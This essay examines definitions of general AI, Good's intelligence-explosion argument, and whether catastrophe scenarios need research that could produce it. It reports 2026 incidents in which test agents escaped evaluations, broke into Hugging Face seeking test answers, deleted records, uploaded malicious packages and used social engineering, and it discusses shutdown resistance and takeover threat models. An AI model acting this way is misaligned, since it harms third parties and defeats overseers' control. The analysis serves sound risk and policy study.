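# Which research could produce general AI, and when it becomes a concern

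## General AI and the scenarios it figures in

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. AI researchers have long wanted to build one, and several of the best-known scenarios of catastrophe from AI begin with somebody succeeding. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI released a model named Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might open the age of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek retelling of a Bloomberg article. Whether Astra or any other system already qualifies as AGI depends partly on which of the many definitions is used.

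### What the terms mean

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for machines that match the brain in complexity and speed and can replace a person in any operation that needs intelligence. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the paper, came up with the phrase independently in 2001. Burnell and colleagues complain that it has since become shorthand for various kinds of very capable system.

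Their own proposal is to profile a system's abilities across ten faculties of thinking (memory, reasoning, attention, social cognition and so on), comparing each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system with a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably fail at some work that most people manage. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly measures systems against a well-educated adult and gives the result as a percentage: 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with a glaring gap in storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, but such uneven abilities are why a plain yes or no is a poor answer to whether a system is general AI.

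Other writers define AGI differently. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts a system as AGI once it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's, which requires a machine to outperform the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A system could meet the first definition but not the second, for example if the best mathematicians were still better than it at mathematics.

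Surveys of AI researchers define "high-level machine intelligence" differently. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. A system that did four in five professions as well as the typical practitioner, but cost twice the wage and could not wire a house, would meet the first definition but fail the second on both cost and ability.

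Even smaller changes in wording affect the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be automated, the date by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of this was about 70 years later, and the researchers could not explain why. In the next round of the survey, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports in Hungarian, the gap was still 56 years.

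Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by comparison with people. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer the term because a system could have enormous effects without human-level cognition. They also point to nuclear weapons, which transformed war and diplomacy but had few uses elsewhere. They count a change as transformative only if it is irreversible in practice.

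Superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives a version that explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is not superintelligent because it outperforms people at only one task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which rates skill and generality on separate scales, cites it as a "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

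Some sceptics think the whole vocabulary is mistaken. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" names no definite property, since there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of time or resources for comparing performance. People are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense either; they are good at what their surroundings and culture trained them to do. This is a fair objection to the idea that AGI will arrive on a single day. It is a weaker objection to the scenarios below, which need only more modest comparisons, such as whether a machine designs AI systems better than the engineers who now do it.

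### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on the theory of intelligent machines for some years, set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It is short enough to give in full:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes every human being, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
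3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, "better than people can design" means better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to the successor's successor.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make.

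*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes Good's condition for the last step, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. But Good's own paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he expected one by 2000.

Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then building the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. One could then educate the baby Newton, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. This kind of loop, in which AI systems build more capable successors, is now usually called recursive self-improvement, though some writers reserve the term for a loop that runs without human help.

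*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) examines the argument premise by premise. The argument requires that intelligence can be compared across systems and that nothing stops able designers from using their ability. War, a decision to stop, or a successful effort at prevention could each do so. The argument does not depend on consciousness, because a machine whose outputs are superintelligent changes the world in the same way whether or not it has an inner life.

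Chalmers also distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea often paired with it. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. Once the programs match human designers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process at some point, but perhaps far above the human level.

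*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises several objections to an intelligence explosion by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. A dog that thinks faster would still lose at chess. Growth that looks explosive on one measure of intelligence can look ordinary on another. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and there may be a limit to intelligence. The dog example is a good objection to an explosion based on speed, but aweak one to Good's argument, which was based on better design. Diminishing returns are the serious difficulty for Good. His steps show at most that each machine could improve on the last, which could be true even if the improvements became too small to produce an explosion. Researchers still disagree about this, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), even as leading companies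 race towards systems that could automate AI research.

### Loss of control and misuse

An intelligence explosion need not be bad, but it becomes a catastrophe if the resulting system works towards something its makers did not intend, which can also happen without an explosion. In Bostrom's well-known illustration, retold by Burden, developers give a superintelligent system the trivial task of making paperclips. Turning the Earth into a paperclip factory would serve the task, and so would stopping anyone who tries to interfere. The story is supported by the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a more intelligent system need not have kinder goals. It is also supported by the claim that certain intermediate steps help with almost any goal. Everitt and colleagues list self-improvement, self-preservation and acquiring resources. An off switch may not solve the problem,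 because a system whose goal puts too little value on shutdown has reason to resist it, while one whose goal puts too much value on shutdown has reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button.

In this picture, the system tirelessly maximises a single quantity. Burden observes that people, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not behave like that, so general intelligence does not require it. It is unclear whether AI systems of that level would. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown and worries more about a few owners controlling what everyone reads, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

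In catastrophic misuse, the system does what a dangerous user wants. The standard examples are hacking, the design of biological weapons, and autonomous weapons. All three appear in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The study defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, so an attack on banks that kills nobody can fall in the same category as a man-made pandemic.

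GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe if nothing further is done. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five. These results cover many risks besides misuse, and the percentages can't be added up because the categories overlap. The researchers also specifically sought people with experience of AI's harms and let some nominate themselves. The figures show how worried such people are, not how often catastrophes occur.

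### How developers make a model, and where trouble could start

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of very long lists of adjustable numbers and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. Training means adjusting the numbers. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next word in an enormous body of text, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch so that the predictions improve. Anything the network encodes about what a contract or a proof is, for example, is there because it helped with prediction, not because someone programmed it in.

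Pretraining made it possible for a single model to be more general. Developers used to build separate language models for translation and for judging the tone of a review. A large pretrained model can do sums, summarise, answer questions and write essays, with only the instructions in its input (the prompt) changing between tasks. Burden describes such models as the first to approach true general-purpose systems.

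Reinforcement learning trains a system on actions instead of predictions. The system tries something, a program or a person scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well for tasks with checkable results, such as winning a game of Go or writing code that passes its tests. It also makes the paperclip story a little less fanciful, because the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what the developers wanted.

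Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). From 1960 to about 2010, the compute used to train leading systems doubled roughly every two years. Estimates for the following decade vary with the period and the data. Burden gives one estimate of 3.4 months per doubling, which multiplies compute by more than eleven each year, and another that slows to 9.9 months, which multiplies it by a little over two.

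Developers build and release a model in several overlapping stages. Research produces ideas and small experiments, such as a new network design or a better way of scoring actions. Training turns an idea into a particular large model, at great expense. Internal use is everything the developer does with that model before outsiders get it, from safety tests to writing the company's own software. Public release gives customers access to the model or, if it is open-weight, lets anyone download its weights.

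An intelligence explosion would most naturally begin in internal use, when a developer sets a model to work on its successor, and it could happen without any customer seeing either model. Loss of control can also begin in internal use, or during training. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Insider.gr reports that hundreds of AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) had coordinated to reach the open internet. The break-in involved no customers. It was not a catastrophe, and it did not require a superintelligence.

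Misuse can begin once someone with bad intentions has access to the system. Release gives the public access, but employees have it earlier, and a thief can get it before release by copying the trained weights. Research alone doesn't start any of these scenarios, because no sufficiently capable system is running at that stage, but it matters because of the systems it makes possible.

The stages matter for policy. TVW reports that the Trump administration has opted for a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, before release. This check can catch a good deal of misuse, but it comes late for anything that has already gone wrong inside the company.

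Good's argument starts from a machine that outdoes people at everything, and Bostrom stipulates that his paperclip-maker is superintelligent. The Hugging Face break-in involved no such system. It is therefore an open question whether these scenarios need candidate research, meaning research that could plausibly produce general AI, or whether narrower systems could do comparable harm. If they do need it, someone has to determine which current laboratory work qualifies, and how an observer could tell that it is close to succeeding when researchers cannot agree on what success would be. Another question is how much evidence people should require before acting, since preparation takes time and waiting for certainty could mean starting too late.

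## Do the scenarios depend on research that can produce general AI?

A common reason for not worrying about catastrophic AI is that nobody is doing the research that could produce it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The catastrophe scenarios need an AI system of a certain capability, usually general AI or superintelligence.
2. Only research able to produce such a system can bring it about.
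3. No such research exists or is near.
4. So there is no present cause for concern.

Steps 1 and 2 make candidate research necessary for the scenarios. Suppose an inspector checks a garage for petrol. If she finds none, she can rule out a petrol fire today, but not an electrical fire, and she has learned little about next week, when a delivery may arrive. If she finds petrol, that doesn't mean a fire is coming, because petrol is necessary for a petrol fire but not sufficient.

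Treating the existence of candidate research as proof of a coming catastrophe would be a mistake of this last kind, since the research may fail or may produce a system that behaves well. The sceptic may be making the other two mistakes, because some scenarios may not need general AI, and the absence of the research today may be a poor guide to when people should start preparing.

### Scenarios that need only a few dangerous skills

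Whether a scenario requires general AI depends largely on how much help the system gets from people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes from AI to human extinction. In the first, AI makes accidents or deliberate misuse far deadlier, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human survival. Only the second typically assumes general AI or superintelligence.

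Their clearest example of the first route is an experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, and the system could not write a letter or plan an attack, but in cases of misuse a person supplies the abilities that the system lacks. The same is true of hacking and persuasion. A criminal who already has a target and a plan needs only a system that finds weaknesses in software, or one that writes messages people believe.

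Some people who doubt the superintelligence stories also make this point. They argue that disaster is more likely to come from people using fairly ordinary AI gullibly, carelessly or maliciously than from a machine with plans of its own. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. Its supporters conclude that takeover scenarios deserve few resources. Whether or not that conclusion is right, the argument counts against step 1, because the dangers it describes are serious and involve no general AI.

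A lasting loss of control, by contrast, does seem to require a broad set of abilities, because no human accomplice makes up for those the system lacks. To cause a catastrophe by itself, a system would have to get into other computers, obtain money or equipment, and keep running while people tried to stop it. Narrow systems can still do damage before anyone has time to react. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which rapid automated trading contributed. But a trading program can't stop someone from switching it off.

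Superintelligence may not be necessary, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a system of roughly human ability could have itself copied many times, and that the copies might coordinate better than people do. A large enough number of them could have a great deal of economic and political influence.

Good's intelligence explosion needs only skill in AI research to start. A machine that was superb at designing AI systems but hopeless at law or plumbing could begin the process, and general AI would then be one of its products. This changes the sceptic's case less than it might seem, because research that could produce an automated AI researcher could plausibly lead to general AI, and so is candidate research anyway. The explosion still depends on research that could produce general AI, but it could start before any system can do every job, so people who watch only for such a system could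 miss the start.

The most famous scenarios are the ones that need superintelligence. According to El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, two of the best-known warnings of 2025, the forecast *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rest on the same chain, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. If any link in that chain fails, the argument fails too. The risk of a terrorist using a good chemistry program doesn't depend on that chain.

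### What developers' test agents did in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and datasets, began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's production systems. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to the test. After disclosing the break-in, OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to assess the models' behaviour.

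Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four similar incidents that Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed between July and September. All occurred in evaluations that mistakenly gave models internet access. One model read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed. Another reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third compromised unrelated accounts before backing off, and a fourth uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

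These incidents show that an AI system can get into real organisations' computers against its developer's wishes without being superintelligent or having hostile intentions. OpenAI called its agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's own analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

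People disagree about how much more the incidents show. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers them significant losses of control. He said at a conference in November that the escaped agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and that similar events could easily happen in financial markets. So far, the incidents have stayed in computer systems and fallen far short of catastrophe. The agents were pursuing tasks given to them by people, who had set up the conditions badly.

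The agents in these incidents ran on general-purpose frontier models, which were skilled at many things besides hacking. So the incidents are good evidence that a system can cause trouble before it is fully general, but poor evidence that a program that could only hack could have done the same.

Counts of incidents also need careful interpretation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. That was about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The rise came when companies were using more agents and journalists had a new reason to write about them.

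In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also been inclined in tests to use social engineering, which means manipulating people to achieve a goal. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 recorded actions. Persuasion is therefore another skill that models can use before anyone agrees that they are general AI.

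### General ability as a by-product

Step 2 can mean two things. If "research able to produce such a system" means any research that could lead to one, whatever its aim, the step is true by definition. If it means only research that aims at general AI, the step is false, because people often discover things while looking for something else. The difference matters for step 3 because it is fairly easy to find out whether anyone is trying to build general AI, but much harder to establish that nobody's work could lead to it.

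Language modelling is the best example of a single narrow training task producing a wide range of skills. The model is trained only to predict the next word, but the text it is trained on covers almost every subject. A model that predicts what follows "the French for bread is" has to encode a little French, and one that predicts the last line of a worked sum has to encode some arithmetic.

Some of the crucial engineering also came from work with a different purpose. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They tested it mainly on translation, so a sceptic could have concluded that they were not trying to build general AI.

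Language modelling shows that broad ability can come from a narrow training task, but not that a laboratory could build general AI without anyone there suspecting it. OpenAI, the company that did the most to turn language models into general-purpose systems, was already discussing the benefits and dangers of human-level AI when it introduced itself to the public in December 2015.

General ability could also come from advances that nobody planned to combine. Swoboda and colleagues consider researchers who work independently, none of them recklessly, but whose results become dangerous when somebody combines them without much thought. Today's AI agents are a modest example of combining separate advances. They typically consist of a language model, further training by reinforcement learning, some way of storing notes, and access to ordinary software such as a web browser, none of which would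 have looked like general AI by itself.

People can profit from this kind of assembly even if they have no interest in general AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a narrow system often needs major changes, or a complete redesign, before it can do a new task. A company that wants to automate fifty kinds of work would rather commission one flexible system than fifty rigid ones. Once machines have taken over the routine tasks, the remaining work demands flexibility, so building a more general system becomes more profitable.

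This limits the usefulness of a popular reassurance from the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote as saying that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one." This is good advice for people who know what they are building, but it is less useful to the inventor of a better translation method, who may not know that it could contribute to such a computer. However, somebody eventually has to join the parts together and pay for the result, and that stage is much easier to recognise than the early ideas.

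### Whether such research exists or is near

Step 3 is an empirical claim that can be true one year and false the next, so reasoning about the nature of intelligence cannot settle it permanently.

Andrew Ng made the best-known case for it in 2015. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he could see no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that would "turn evil". He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and gave machine translation as evidence. The best systems had been trained on practically every text that existed in both English and Chinese, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

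Ng said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In some hundreds of years, if people have settled there, overcrowding and pollution might be killing Martians and the problem would be pressing, but he thought it was not productive to work on it in 2015. In an interview with Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers*, he said that almost all recent projects were about specialised tasks, and that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

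Most of this was a fair description of the field in 2015. AI systems were specialised, and their translations were often bad. Ng may also have been right that human-level AI needed new ideas, but he had no way of knowing how soon they would come, and the transformer arrived two years later. Not all of the things he said were missing matter to the scenarios. For instance, he told Splinter that most of the people he talked to did not think they were on a path to sentience. That may be true, but none of the scenarios requires a sentient machine.

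Ten years later, sceptics had survey evidence too. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. This is a serious reason to doubt that scaling alone will be enough, but a weaker reason to believe step 3, because a respondent who doubts scaling could still think that somebody is already working on the missing piece.

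The Brookings article goes further and says there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. It dates from July 2025, and newer models have overtaken the ones it discusses. The article also describes AI models as tools that do nothing unless people tell them to. That was literally true of the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later, since people had told them to do well on a test, but nobody had told them to break in.

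Confident experts have been badly wrong about such things before. In an article for *Scientific American*, Russell recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows only that such a mistake is possible. Experts can also expect an advance too soon, as Good did when he predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude more cautiously that, because experts disagree so widely about when general AI will come, nobody should be very confident that it is near or that it is not.

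### From "not near" to "no concern"

Even if step 3 is true, step 4 does not follow. The first three steps show at most that certain catastrophes will not happen soon, whereas step 4 is about what people should be doing now. The sceptic also needs the premise that there will still be enough time to prepare once the dangerous research appears.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell compares superintelligent AI to an asteroid. If astronomers found in 2019 that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He also thinks Ng's Mars comparison is the wrong one, because in 2015 nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. Russell would compare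 that spending to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar reply to Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive. He counted one of the options, "more than 25 years", as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and inferred that the experts who chose it saw no threat. But a person can expect a disaster in forty years and still want to start work on it today.

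Russell's asteroid analogy does not fully answer Ng, who made two claims. Ng thought that dangerous AI was far away, but he also said that he didn't know how to work on it productively. The second claim is stronger. Astronomers who have found an asteroid know its mass and path, but in 2015 nobody knew what general AI would be made of, which made it hard to design safeguards for it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy separate these claims. They list four beliefs, and think that a person who ignores the risk completely must be confident of at least one of them:

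- General AI is very remote.
- It would pose no major risk even if someone built it.
- Very little useful work is possible yet.
- It would not matter if AI destroyed humanity.

They reject the third because early research might show that whole classes of design are unsafe, and it would be better to learn this before companies invest heavily in them. This argument was somewhat speculative in 2014 but is much less so now that investigators have actual escapes to study. Ng's second claim has held up less well than his first.

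People may not notice a dangerous AI in time to step in. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July 2026, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, according to Hindustan Times. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. This was one failure at one company, which then investigated it, but it weakens the objection that people will have plenty of chances to intervene. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, raised a version of that objection in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice AI wiping out humanity and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.

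### Whether present harms deserve the attention instead

Many sceptics care more about priorities than forecasting. Ng worried more about jobs, which machines might take faster than industrialisation had taken the jobs of farm workers. By 2017 he was saying that talk of evil AI whitewashed this problem, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). The philosopher Alfred Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures.

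The AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, adds a political argument. It says that companies tell investors general AI is imminent, and that governments use the race to build it as an excuse to ignore the harm existing systems do to people. It also says that warnings about extinction help the industry by making flawed products look immensely powerful. This argument clearly has some merit, since a company that says its product may end the world is also claiming that the product works.

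However, the evidence is against the distraction argument as a claim about ordinary people's attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of the dangers of AI. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, concern about current problems remained high even among people who had just read dramatic warnings. The experiments measured what individuals said in a survey, not whether the same warnings shift research budgets or parliamentary time, which is what the AI Now Institute is worried about.

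The evidence on that question is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues argue that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment than talk of extinction. They also point to California, where the governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on current problems such as deepfakes. One state's legislation doesn't prove much, but it isn't what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

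Campaigners on present harms may face less competition from warnings of extinction than they suppose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested such messages on 1,063 respondents.

General AI could deserve some funding even if present harms deserve most of it. People already study how to deflect asteroids, although on the more pessimistic estimates that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, the chance of one threatening civilisation in the next hundred years is no more than about 0.1%. The Brookings article, though sceptical, recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, and that research continue on making AI systems do what people intend.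 A person can accept this division of resources and still reject step 4.

### For which scenarios the precondition holds

An intelligence explosion and a takeover by a superintelligent system both require research that could produce general AI. If someone could show that no such research exists, or will exist for a long time, that would be a good reason to set these two scenarios aside for now. But they would have to consider all work that might lead to general AI, including commercial work with modest aims, and not just the projects that advertise it as their goal.

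Catastrophic misuse does not require research that can produce general AI, because a model with a dangerous skill and a person willing to use it for harm may be enough. Losses of control on the scale of those in 2026 do not require it either, because those involved models whose status as general AI is still disputed.

The hardest case is a lasting loss of control to many copies of a system that is capable but not superintelligent. This would take broader abilities than a trading program has, and probably broader than the Hugging Face agents had, but nobody knows how much broader. A weaker form of the precondition may hold here. The scenario needs research that makes systems broadly capable, but those systems could be capable enough some time before anyone would call them general AI.

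## How to tell which research could produce general AI

A sceptic who claims that nobody is doing candidate research needs a way to recognise it, and so does a government that wants to regulate it. There are four obvious tests:

- Aim: research counts if the people doing it say they want to build general AI.
- Sufficiency: a research programme counts if it would produce general AI, supposing that the work went well and the researchers had whatever money, staff and computers they could realistically obtain.
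- Contribution: research counts if it makes the path to general AI materially shorter, whatever its purpose.
- Scale: research counts if it involves training a model with more than a certain amount of training compute.

Aim and scale are fairly easy to check, but they are only indirect evidence, since research can have both and still be unable to produce general AI. Sufficiency and contribution are closer to what matters, but applying them requires forecasting where the research will lead.

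### What researchers say they are building

In 2017, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published the first attempt to list every project to build general AI, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Seth Baum, who runs the institute and wrote the survey, went through eleven earlier technical surveys, eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and web search results. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

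Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the search with extra sources, including a database of companies, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries. With the same methods, they counted 70 projects in 36 countries that had been active in 2017, so the field had hardly grown. The first survey had missed about a third of those 70 projects, partly because some were not yet public.

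A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of work in the previous three years, even if it had since disbanded. It also had to call itself an AGI project, or be trying to build something that people would consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Simulated brains qualified. Projects that talked about AGI but showed little sign of working on it went on a separate list.

The most important rule concerned deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Fitzgerald and colleagues included deep learning projects only if their stated goal was to build AGI, because there was too much deep learning to examine project by project. Including all of it would have led to the unremarkable conclusion that there was a lot of it. The researchers also noted that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could ever produce AGI.

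This was sensible for their purposes, but a list based on aims can miss relevant research. The list included OpenAI and DeepMind but left out Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, because it was "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". Yet *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the transformer three years earlier, and four of its eight authors did that work at Google Brain.

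The survey also left out an IBM project to build brain-like chips, because it was about hardware, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, because it worked on safety. It left out an AI project at the software company Salesforce because the surveyors could find no AGI research there, although its chief scientist reportedly hoped to build AGI.

The list also included many projects that seem unlikely to make much progress. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, and several were hobby-sized efforts on the code-sharing site. Counting projects to judge how close general AI is would give these small projects the same weight as DeepMind.

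Aims are also easy to hide or change. A company might exaggerate its interest in AGI to attract investors, and would probably stop mentioning AGI if a law imposed extra duties on anyone who mentioned it. The survey describes its count of 72 as a minimum because it used only public information and searched mainly in English.

### Whether a programme would be enough

The sufficiency test is the closest to the plain meaning of "could produce general AI", but it is trivial if "success" means reaching the programme's goal. Any programme that aims at general AI would then pass, however poor its methods. So "success" has to mean that the technical steps work. For example, the new memory system stores what it is meant to store, or the larger model makes as few errors as its designers predicted. The test is then whether those steps would together be enough to produce general AI.

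The condition about resources matters too. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, takes an action only once it has proved that the action is the best available. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, this would require infinite computing power, so nobody could build general AI with it. In less extreme cases, a programme that needs more computing than anyone can afford this year may become sufficient in five years if chips get cheaper or investors provide more money, even if the research itself has not changed.

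Brain simulation is the clearest example of a research programme that would be sufficient to produce general AI. A complete and faithful simulation of a human brain should be able to do the intellectual work the original could do, so we don't need a theory of intelligence to see that it would be general AI. It is hard to know how faithful the simulation has to be, and whether anyone could afford it.

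Most other approaches come with no such guarantee. Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted to assess how capable each project was of building AGI, but decided their methods were not suited to it. Funding and talent are often secret, and experts disagree about which technical approaches are viable. The researchers used each project's size as a rough substitute and warned that it could be misleading.

Sufficiency is also a poor test for single pieces of research, though it is a reasonable one for organisations. No paper has been enough to produce general AI, and probably none will be. But a large company can combine its own work with everything others have published, so its whole programme might be sufficient even if each of its own discoveries is minor.

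### What counts as a contribution

The most detailed attempt to write a test of contribution into law is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. They mainly want to prevent superintelligence, but they want the halt to come before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research, so their rules must also identify candidate research.

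Article VIII of the draft restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make it harder to verify that countries are complying. It lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- methods for spreading training across many places, so that it could escape monitoring, or for evading the treaty's compute limits;
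- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, is exempt as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

Officials of the coalition would then class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available for review. Nobody could do prohibited research, and governments could not fund, teach or publish it. Article VIII does not specify which research belongs in which class, leaving that to later decisions. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

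The main problem with this test is that it is vague, because it puts no numbers on "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically". Suppose a student finds a way to cut the cost of training by 2%. That doesn't sound dramatic, so Article VIII seems to allow it. But in their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train or more capable. Under that reading, the student's discovery would be restricted.

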